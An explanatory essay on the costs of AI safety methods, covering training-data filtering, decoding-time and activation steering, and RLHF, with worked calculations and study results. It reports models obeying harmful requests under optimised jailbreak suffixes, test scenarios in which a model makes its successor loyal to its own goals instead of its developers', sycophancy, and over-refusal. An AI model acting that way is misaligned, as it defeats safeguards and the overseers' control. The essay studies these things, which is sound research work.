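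Li and colleagues trained a toy model with only four dimensions for twelve patterns. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was unusually high, and it fell towards the average as they added examples. Toxicity would be rare in the same way in a corpus with almost no abuse. The evidence from OLMo is more modest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from parts of the model's activations, and these were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 4chan text than in one trained without it. However, more of the classifiers were highly accurate, and steering uses only the parts of the activations whose classifiers are most accurate.

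The best share of 4chan text was 10 per cent for a small model with little training, and Li and colleagues expect it to differ for other models. They also tested the models on 200 harmful requests, adding text that a search program had optimised to make them comply. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of requests with the clean model and 38.5 per cent with the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

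### Rewriting harmful text and adding good examples

Developers may be able to teach a model about abuse without showing it the original. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored the documents in a large web corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 for harm and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After that they rarely obeyed such requests. But safety training often wears off when someone trains a model further for another purpose, so the researchers gave each model a short course of maths problems and tested it again:

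| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on the most harmful documents | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same documents | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. This makes sense if complying with a harmful request takes mostly ordinary skills, such as writing an email or a list of instructions, which a model can also learn from clean text. To refuse, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, and a model trained only on safe documents has had few examples to learn this from.

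The rewritten documents kept the facts but changed how they were presented. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Maini and colleagues also put a warning tag in harmful documents. As the model wrote, the program discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to be followed by the tag. This reduced the share of harmful requests the model obeyed to about 8 per cent.

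The models with these additions did about as well on standard benchmarks as the model trained on everything. It is less clear whether they became too cautious. Maini and colleagues mention a modest rise in over-refusal (declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) in their introduction, but their detailed results show no increase.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, much the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered the corpus. They again found that models pretrained only on safe documents were the least safe before post-training. With ordinary sampling, starting with safe documents and adding the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining often worked best. Average benchmark scores hardly differed, at 36.1 per cent for safe documents alone and 37.2 per cent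 with the additions from the start. Scores on trivia questions differed more, at 6.0 and 12.7 per cent. The rewritten documents may have restored facts that filtering removed.

Adding text also worked better than removing it in an experiment on a different harm. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model behaves badly partly because it was trained on so much text about AI systems that behave badly. They tested 6.9-billion-parameter models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

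An ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time on the scenarios that the researchers used to plan the new text. Removing most discussion of AI, which meant discarding about 9 per cent of the documents, lowered this to 31 per cent. Keeping that discussion and adding about 1 per cent machine-written text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. The added text included thousands of documents for each of these scenarios, so the model was close to being trained on the test itself. But the rate also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on 1,503 other scenarios that the researchers had held back. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set were 34 per cent for the ordinary model and 9 per cent for the model trained with the added text.

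Adding the new text lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent, depending on when it entered training. On an easy science test, the score fell from 85 to 74 per cent when the text was present throughout training, but only to 83 per cent when the researchers added it near the end. The drop to 9 per cent may overstate the improvement, because choosing the better of two written answers is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

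Tice and colleagues also trained a model with extra text about badly behaved AI. It chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often afterward. As in the 4chan finding, the model trained on more examples of a fault was easier to correct.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering was much more successful in *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), which aimed to remove knowledge of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. A less strict version passed those documents to a classifier, which put many of them back. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed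 for training.

To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the researchers asked questions about related but less sensitive biology. They asked these both as ordinary multiple choice and in a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25 per cent in either format.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Harder version | General ability | Last word of a passage |
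|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% | 47.1% |
| Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% | 47.3% |
| Gentle | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% | 51.8% |

General ability is the average score on four tests. The last column shows the score on one of them, passage completion, which is the closest of the four to a test of fluency. Filtering didn't lower that score. On the harder version of the biology questions, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

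The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within several hundred steps. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. But the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt, so filtering offers weak protection if a model can search the web.

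### Why abuse and knowledge respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can remove precise knowledge from a model but not a tendency to behave in some way. A laboratory procedure consists of many exact details that appear in few documents, and a model can't work them out from the rest of the corpus. If those documents are filtered out, the model doesn't learn the procedure, and an attacker who wants to teach it has to find them and train the model on them. By one estimate, the dataset and test questions used in this research cost more than $200,000 to make.

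A model can learn to write insults from ordinary text, because any large collection of novels and news reports contains cruelty, contempt and the words to express them. Removing openly abusive documents from the training data therefore leaves most of what a model needs to write abuse, but few clear examples of what abuse is. The model then represents toxicity poorly, so steering has no clear direction to move away from, and post-training starts from a weaker representation.

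O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, but they tested one of the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* with their own methods. It wasn't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than an unfiltered model. Different tests alone therefore don't explain the contrast between the two kinds of harm. The models still differed in size and training, so a better experiment would filter both abuse and technical knowledge from the same corpus.

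### Costs at a larger scale

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and filtering may reduce performance more in larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text, not harmful text, and reports that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers would normally throw away. If that also holds for harmful documents, filtering them out could make a large model perform worse even when it has no effect on a small one.

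The tests of ability leave a bigger gap. They consist mostly of next-token loss and questions with short answers, which would detect incoherent prose but not fictional villains that have become bland. There is good evidence that a model can stay coherent and knowledgeable without harmful text, but very little evidence about its style.

Filtering is also hard to revise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, points out that filtering requires access to the training process and a lot of computing. Each of the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so correcting a mistake in the filter means spending those hours again.

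In *No Safe Dose* (2026), removing unsafe pictures from the training data of image generators barely affected quality, but the models still produced some unsafe images even when the filter could detect no unsafe pictures left in the data. Further training on only safe pictures then increased the rate of unsafe images. Text models may behave differently, but both findings resemble the results for abuse.

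Some developers already combine filtering with post-training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the model's corpus. They then trained one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, and trained the final model to learn from both.

### Persuasion and fraud

Filtering the training data probably does little to stop a model from writing persuasive text, because such text depends on ordinary facts and grammar. An argument for a higher minimum wage uses wage statistics, a few economic terms and well-formed sentences. These appear throughout news reports, textbooks and parliamentary debates, and a model that had never seen them couldn't summarise the news.

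A developer could instead remove sales manuals and guides to propaganda, but this might not make the model much less persuasive. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told a model only to inform people about a conspiracy theory, it changed their beliefs about as much as when they told it to persuade. If people change their minds mainly because of the information, a model doesn't need to have read about persuasion techniques to persuade them. Training on clean text wouldn't prevent falsehoods either, as the argument about birthdays shows.

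Fraud poses the same problem, because a scam can match a courier's genuine message word for word. Removing personal data, as Beam's developers did, makes it harder to get a victim's details out of the model. But even a filtered model can use information in its prompt, so a criminal who already has the details can paste them in.

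## What steering a model away from harmful text does to its prose

A developer who can't afford to pretrain a new model on different text can steer an existing one while it generates text. Steering needs no new corpus and is easy to switch off, but it changes the probabilities or activations that made the text fluent, so it can damage the prose. Most experiments have found some damage. A short calculation shows that almost all of it is avoidable on ordinary prompts.

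### The cost of a perfect filter

The earlier calculation for a perfect method, with 1 per cent of texts harmful, works for any share. The simplest perfect filter lets the model finish, checks the text, discards it if it is harmful and tries again. If a share *e* of the model's possible continuations of a prompt is harmful, weighted by how likely the model is to write them, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is

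KL = −ln(1 − *e*).

No other way of removing all the harmful text changes the model less. For any distribution Q that never produces harmful text,

KL(Q from original) = KL(Q from filtered) − ln(1 − *e*),

and the first term on the right is zero only if Q is the filtered distribution itself. Otherwise it is positive.

| Share of continuations that are harmful | KL divergence (nats) | Average number of attempts |
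|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 100 |

A perfect filter therefore barely changes a model's output on ordinary prompts, and changes it substantially only where most continuations are harmful. Suppose a crime writer's prompt ends just as a gang leader begins to threaten a shopkeeper. If nearly every natural continuation counts as abusive, the filter keeps only the rare ones in which the gang leader changes his mind or the phone rings. Those texts may be perfectly grammatical, but they don't continue the scene the way the writer wanted.

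No check for harmful text is perfect, and generating 100 drafts to keep one is slow. Most methods therefore steer the model token by token, before anyone knows how the text will end.

### Judging a text before it is finished

In principle, steering token by token can match the perfect filter exactly. Before each choice, the program multiplies each candidate token's probability by the chance that the text will end up harmless if the model picks that token, then rescales the results to sum to one.

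*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", which may lead to an assault if the next word is "her". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "her" a probability of 0.5, "his" 0.3 and "a" 0.2, and that the text stays harmless half the time after "her" and 98 per cent of the time after the other two. The perfect filter lowers "her" to 0.34 and raises "his" to 0.40 and "a" to 0.26. It keeps "her" as an option because the sentence can still continue harmlessly, for example with "grabbed her coat and handed it to her".

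In practice nobody knows the chance of a harmless ending, so every method has to estimate it. The crudest estimate is a word ban, which treats the chance as zero for words on a list and as one for all others. No sensible list would contain "her", so a ban doesn't prevent the assault. Bans also remove harmless text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) points out that a model that can't write "kill" can't discuss killing cancer cells.

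GeDi, a method from 2020, uses a second language model that can write in either a toxic or a non-toxic style. For each candidate token, the program estimates how likely the text is to be non-toxic by comparing the text's probability in each style. PPLM ("plug and play language model"), from the same year, changes the activations instead. A classifier estimates toxicity from the activations, and the program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would lower the estimate fastest. The program moves the activations in that direction before the model picks a token. This is so slow that Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on only 1,000 of their 10,000 prompts.

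### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, compares the predictions of two extra models. They trained one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They trained another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step the program combines their probabilities with those of the model it is steering:

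P′(token) ∝ P(token) × ( P⁺(token) / P⁻(token) )^α.

P is the steered model's own probability, P⁺ is the expert's, and P⁻ is the anti-expert's. The exponent α sets how strong the steering is, and ∝ means the program rescales the results to sum to one.

In the invented example, suppose the expert gives "her", "his" and "a" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The ratios of expert to anti-expert are 0.5, 2 and 1.5. Liu and colleagues used α = 2, which squares the ratios to 0.25, 4 and 2.25. Multiplying these by the base model's probabilities and rescaling gives "her" a probability of 0.07, "his" 0.68 and "a" 0.25. The perfect filter would have left "her" at 0.34, so DExperts loses most of the harmless sentences that begin with it. DExperts also makes "his" more likely relative to "a" than it was in the base model, although both were equally safe.

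Two precautions limit the damage. The first is to use an expert as well as an anti-expert. Online comments differ from other web text in more than toxicity, so a model steered away from the anti-expert alone would also avoid their chatty style. The expert learned from the same kind of comments, so dividing its probability by the anti-expert's mostly cancels out the style. The second precaution is to discard every token outside the steered model's own nucleus before combining the probabilities. Otherwise, a word like "soup" with a probability of one in 100,000 could become a likely choice if the expert happened to give it 300 times the anti-expert's probability, because squaring that ratio multiplies the word's probability by 90,000.

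Liu and colleagues had each method write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each non-toxic opening from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, and the continuations' average perplexity under a larger version of GPT-2.

| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 Large) | 52.0% | 25.45 |
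| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.58 |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.02 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.41 |

If every continuation was equally likely to be toxic, about 2.9 per cent of GPT-2's were toxic, and DExperts reduced that to about 0.5 per cent. A perfect filter would have removed only the toxic continuations, which could have raised the average perplexity from 25.45 to at most 26.2 (25.45 divided by 0.971). By this measure, even the best method in the table changed the text far more than necessary.

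But perplexity overstated the loss of quality. Liu and colleagues showed people 240 pairs of continuations, one by DExperts and one by plain GPT-2, and the raters found the two equally fluent. A version of GPT-2 calculated the perplexity, so the score probably rose whenever the text differed from what GPT-2 usually writes, even if readers didn't mind the difference. However, the continuations were only twenty tokens long, too short to show whether a story stays coherent, and a comparison of 240 pairs could easily miss a small difference in fluency.

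The same researchers used DExperts to make GPT-2 write positive text, training the two extra models on film reviews. After neutral openings, the share of positive continuations rose from 50 to 94 per cent. After openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, it reached only 36 per cent. Perplexity rose from 29.28 to 45.83, a larger increase than in the toxicity experiment. That is roughly what the calculation for a perfect filter would lead us to expect when nearly all of a model's continuations are unwanted, though the researchers also steered more strongly here, with α at 3.2.

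DExperts needs only the steered model's output, so it works on models whose internal workings are hidden. Liu and colleagues applied it to a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent. The method also needs little training text. Trained on about 650 toxic comments, it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did.

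### The replication of DExperts

Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smallest version of GPT-2. Steering with DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 per cent to zero, but it raised the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, a long wait in a chat. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long as running one, so a better implementation could probably avoid much of the tenfold increase.

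They didn't measure fluency, but it seems to have suffered. Their first attempts produced repetitive text, so they lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a penalty for repeated words.

They then tried openings from ToxiGen, a collection of hostile statements about minorities that mostly avoid slurs and swearing. Even with steering, 1.5 per cent of the continuations were toxic. The anti-expert had learned from openly abusive comments, so it would plausibly be worse at recognising hatred expressed without slurs. However, Surana and colleagues didn't run plain GPT-2 on these openings, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped. The true rate may also be higher, because Perspective, which scored the results, often misses such hatred.

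Continuations of the ToxiGen openings took 3.2 seconds on average, which Surana and colleagues interpret as the method doing more work on difficult prompts and still failing. A simpler explanation is that they had raised the maximum length from 20 tokens to 30. DExperts does the same calculation for every token, so that change alone would raise the average from 2.0 seconds to about 3.0.

### A fixed push on the activations

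Basic activation steering adds the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations at every step, whether or not the text is harmful.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out what such a push should gain and lose. They score behaviour as B, the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, so B runs from −1 to 1. For a push of strength *r*, they proved that

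B(*r*) ≥ tanh( *c* × *r* + arctanh B(0) ),

where *c* measures how cleanly the push separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The formula is easier to read as odds, because each unit of strength multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by at least e^(2*c*).

Their second result concerns questions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. If the model answers such a question correctly with probability P₀ before steering, then in the tightest version of the bound

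P(*r*) ≤ P₀ / ( P₀ + (1 − P₀) × (1 + *d*²*r*²/2) ),

where *d* measures how much noise the push adds to the model's choice between answers. For example, take a model that gives an acceptable answer a quarter of the time, so B(0) is −0.5, and answers 80 per cent of unrelated questions correctly. With *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, which are both within the ranges that fitted Wolf and colleagues' measurements, the bounds are:

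| Strength of push | Acceptable answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 78% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 69% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 49% |

At first, behaviour improves in proportion to the steering strength, by about 23 percentage points for each half-unit. The loss of correct answers grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 roughly quadruples the loss, from half a point to two points. Weak steering therefore improves behaviour much more than it reduces correct answers. By a strength of 2.5, there is almost no bad behaviour left to remove, and stronger steering mostly just reduces correct answers.

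The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The first requires that a straight boundary separate acceptable from unacceptable answers in the model's last layer of activations, and that the push point across it. The second requires that the push be random with respect to the right and wrong answers to unrelated questions. Even then, the bound holds only with a certain probability, about 80 per cent if ten tokens share most of the model's probability. The full formula also contains a factor that loosens the bound. The table sets this factor to one, but Wolf and colleagues found values of 0.5 or less, so the last column illustrates the shape of the loss but doesn't guarantee its size.

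Their experiments produced curves of the predicted shape. They steered two versions of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, towards or away from racism and compliance with harmful requests. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's usual behaviour in every case, with a moderate loss in performance. They measured that loss on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, so the results don't directly show what happens to prose.

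CausalDetox, a method from Wang and colleagues, steers only the attention heads that seem most responsible for toxic text and leaves most of the model unchanged. Attention heads are the components that collect information from earlier tokens. In tests with Llama 3 8B and prompts derived from ToxiGen, the average toxicity score fell from 0.250 to 0.183, while perplexity, their measure of fluency, rose only from 13.01 to 13.02.

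The result depends heavily on the strength of the push. This table gives their results for the same model on another set of prompts, with a language model's rating of fluency from 0 to 2:

| Steering | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 13.00 | 1.47 |
| 36 heads, strength 5 | 0.364 | 13.44 | 1.37 |
| 36 heads, strength 10 | 0.226 | 21.88 | 0.79 |
| 72 heads, strength 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |

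The gentlest setting removed about a quarter of the toxicity with little loss of fluency. The strongest removed nearly all of it but left the text close to incoherent, and incoherent text is seldom abusive. Mistral 7B, another open model, lost fluency more abruptly. Going from 10 heads to 18 at strength 5 raised its perplexity from 9.39 to 71.76 and lowered its fluency from 1.82 to 0.30. A developer would have to find the safe range of settings separately for each model.

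Wang and colleagues also had two people rate 60 outputs from each version of Llama without knowing which was which. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, and fluency slightly, from 1.89 to 1.79. The drop in toxicity amounts to three or four outputs out of 60, so it could easily be chance. The automatic scores are stronger evidence that the method reduces toxicity, but the classifier that produced them has its own faults.

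### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remove part of the activations instead of adding to them. They had a model continue toxic openings and deleted one token at a time to find which ones caused the toxicity. They then calculated which changes in the last layer of activations would most affect the probability of those tokens, and kept the few directions that accounted for most of the effect. As the model writes, the program subtracts a share of the activations along those directions and leaves the parts at right angles to them unchanged.

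In Mistral 7B, this method lowered the average toxicity score from 50.4 to 31.4 per cent. It also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text from 7.71 to 9.19, an increase of 19 per cent. This perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts human writing, whereas the perplexities in the earlier tables measure how surprising a model's own writing is. In a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, perplexity rose by 36 per cent. The method barely changed GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score, which went from 54.3 to 53.9 per cent, although an earlier technique more than halved it. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models don't represent toxicity distinctly enough for their method.

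They also gave the models seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. Mistral's average score rose from 69.6 to 70.0 per cent with steering, even though the steered model was clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers often cite tests like these as evidence that a safety method preserves ability, but the tests have short answers and are evidently poor at detecting damage to prose.

The examples that Singh and colleagues publish are also less fluent and coherent than they say. Given the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full", the steered model continued with "of it" and then turned to experts who insist that the economy is recovering. Another reply ended with "I'm a writer" three times in a row. But the unsteered model also fell into loops, including on the first of these openings, so steering didn't cause all of the bad writing.

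### Steering only as much as the text needs

A fixed push changes everything the model writes, including harmless text that a perfect filter would leave alone. One remedy is to let a classifier decide when to push. When Singh and colleagues did this with Mistral, toxicity fell further than with a fixed push, to 28.6 per cent, and perplexity rose less, from 7.71 to 8.58. Perplexity would not have risen if the classifier had never reacted to ordinary text, so it must still have been interfering with some harmless passages.

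*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes TIDE, a method that adjusts a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, until a classifier gives the completion a low enough toxicity score. TIDE makes several copies of the embeddings with small random changes, generates a completion from each and scores the completions with Perspective. From the scores it estimates which direction lowers toxicity, and it moves the embeddings a short way in that direction. It stops if the model's next completion scores below 0.5 and otherwise starts another round. Even a harmless prompt is therefore changed at least once, but the changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

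They compared TIDE with reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which uses a trained model to score each possible next token and favours those with good scores. This table shows results for Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, on the 1,199 openings in RealToxicityPrompts that most often lead to toxic text. Each method wrote three completions per opening, and the number after RAD is the steering strength.

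| Method | Openings with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 4.28 |
| RAD, 10 | 20.2% | 4.41 |
| RAD, 50 | 8.8% | 5.18 |
| RAD, 100 | 5.4% | 7.06 |
| RAD, 500 | 2.3% | 47.23 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 4.20 |

With RAD, cutting the share of toxic completions by the first 21 percentage points raised perplexity by 0.9, while cutting it by the final three raised perplexity by 40. TIDE removed nearly all of the toxicity without raising perplexity.

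TIDE worked best with Qwen. On the same openings, perplexity rose by 47 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, 36 per cent with Gemma 2 2B and 34 per cent with GPT-2 Large. Llama still wrote something toxic for 6 per cent of the openings.

The low toxicity rates are also less impressive because TIDE achieves them almost by definition. It keeps trying until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and the researchers count a text as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the same completions with a different classifier. At similar perplexity, TIDE's average toxicity on Qwen was 0.091 and RAD's was 0.237, so most of the gain seems to be real. They didn't compare TIDE with simply drawing another completion whenever one fails. TIDE generates nine completions in each round, and nine ordinary attempts would often include a harmless one, at least at a temperature high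 enough for the attempts to differ.

The results on milder prompts fit the calculation for a perfect filter. On a set of 23,679 openings, Llama wrote something toxic for only 0.3 per cent. TIDE nearly always stopped after one round, and perplexity stayed about the same, at 3.77 compared with 3.79. RAD at strength 100 raised it to 4.44. A method that steers hard even when the text is harmless can damage every text to prevent a few toxic ones.

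Checking completed texts takes longer. TIDE took about 3 seconds per prompt with Qwen and 9 with Llama, compared with about 1 for RAD. TIDE also can't show the user a reply as the model writes it, because it needs the complete text before it can check it.

In the same comparison, DExperts reduced the share of openings with a toxic completion on GPT-2 Large only from 63.9 to 56.2 per cent, whereas Surana and colleagues had found no toxic text at all with their openings. Saglam and Kalogerias used much harder openings and a temperature of 0.1, at which the model almost always chooses the most probable token. The nucleus may then often contain just one token, in which case the expert and anti-expert could not change the choice. Reported gains from steering depend heavily on the openings and the temperature, so figures from different papers are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

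### Who bears the cost

A small average loss of fluency can fall mostly on text about a few groups of people. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) cites two 2021 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, which found that detoxified models had higher perplexity on text related to marginalised groups. Higher perplexity means the models are worse at predicting that text, so they are likely to be worse at continuing it too.

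Biased classifiers explain much of this, and the formula for a perfect filter gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. A classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on tweets wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English. If a filter made the same errors on a model's harmless writing, its divergence would be −ln 0.54, or 0.62 nats, on African American English and −ln 0.91, or 0.09 nats, on white-aligned English. The change is more than six times as large for African American English, and none of it improves safety, because the text being filtered is harmless. A user who writes in the dialect might find that the model avoids replying in it, or does so only stiffly.

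DExperts can acquire the same bias from its training comments, even though it has no separate classifier. If abusive comments mention gay people more often than other comments do, the anti-expert will give the word "gay" a higher probability than the expert does. If the anti-expert's probability is twice the expert's, an α of 2 cuts the word's probability to about a quarter of its original value before rescaling, even in a sentence about a wedding.

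Yang and colleagues measured how differently models write about different groups, such as men and women. DExperts had the lowest toxicity of the models they compared, but it was more biased in this sense than GPT-2 without steering. Their own method reduces both toxicity and bias. To limit the damage to fluency, it rewrites any text whose perplexity exceeds a set limit, this time changing fewer of the model's layers.

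People also disagree about what is toxic, so the same change can suit one reader and annoy another. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of adjusting Llama 3.1 8B to individual users without retraining it. They estimated each user's sensitivity to insults, profanity, threats and other kinds of toxicity from the answers that person had rated badly. They then measured the difference in toxicity between the model's answer and the answer the user had liked best.

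All seven methods reduced this gap, by between 28 and 47 per cent. The most successful method placed an instruction and a few examples before the user's prompt. However, it fitted individual users less well than most of the other methods, because it mainly made the text milder for everyone. It also scored lowest on a test of general knowledge.

Diaconescu and colleagues report that the results varied between demographic groups, and that for one group steering moved the answers further from what its members preferred. They used only 200 prompts, so a result for a single group could be due to chance. But few other studies of steering check for such differences, and an average over all users would have hidden this one.

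## What training a model to be safe costs

Unlike steering, which has to correct a model every time it writes, post-training changes the model once, so it doesn't slow down replies. Nearly every chat model has gone through it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that people would rate highly. RLHF can also reduce some of the model's abilities, make it refuse harmless requests and make its writing more uniform.

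### Ratings, rewards and a penalty for change

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that gives each answer a score, *r*. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer:

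P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the rater should prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If A scores two points higher, that rises to 88 per cent.

In the last step, the model answered prompts by itself, and training adjusted it to maximise

average of [ r(answer) − b × ln( P′(answer) / P(answer) ) ].

P is the probability of an answer before this step, and P′ is its probability afterwards. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, so *b* is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer, even if it were gibberish that exploited a flaw in the reward model.

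With the penalty, the best possible model is the original one with every answer reweighted:

P*(answer) = P(answer) × e^(r/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This follows from rewriting the quantity that training maximises as b × ln Z − b × KL(P′ from P*). The first term doesn't depend on P′, and the second is never positive, so the maximum comes when P′ equals P*.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a colleague, and the model has only two possible answers. It tells a cruel joke with probability 0.6 and a kind one with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores the kind joke one point higher. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the kind joke by e^(1/b):

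| Penalty strength, *b* | Cruel jokes | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.86 |

A weaker penalty gives a safer model that is further from the original. The perfect filter from the previous section would remove every cruel joke at a divergence of 0.92 nats. This filter is the limiting case in which all harmless answers have the same reward and harmful ones have a reward of minus infinity.

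Real reward models also score some harmless answers higher than others, and the formula magnifies those differences too. OpenAI set *b* to 0.02, so if one harmless answer scores 0.1 points more than another, the optimum multiplies its odds against the other by e⁵, or about 148. Training probably stops well short of the optimum, but a slight preference among the raters could still change a model's style a great deal without making it safer. OpenAI's instructions encouraged the contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" it.

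### The losses in InstructGPT

RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, at choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, and at translating from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by also training the model to predict the next token in passages from GPT-3's original training text, using eight passages for every answer it generated during RLHF. The model then chose endings better than GPT-3, but was still slightly worse at reading comprehension and translation.

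When the researchers instead strengthened the penalty in a small version of the model, raising *b* a hundredfold to 2, the losses remained and the reward fell considerably. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. It does not directly limit how the model's behavior changes on other text, such as a French newspaper article.

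The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 on 85 per cent of prompts. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. If the alignment tax is the loss of ability that matters to users, InstructGPT's tax was negative.

The training's effect on safety is less clear. InstructGPT wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic texts than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but about as many without that instruction. When instructed to use offensive language, it wrote far more than GPT-3. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, so the model mainly became better at following instructions.

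The loss also seemed to shrink in larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which RLHF lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. Large models may have enough spare capacity to learn new behaviour without overwriting old skills. However, most comparisons of this kind cover only two to five sizes of one model.

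Canale also measured how the amount of training needed to correct a fault changes with model size, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model ten times larger needed about three times as much computing as the smaller one to correct its stated preferences for risky behaviour, but about 10 per cent less to correct false answers. The result for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, was inconclusive. In these tests, the models only had to choose between two answers, which is much easier than writing a good one.

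### The safety tax on reasoning models

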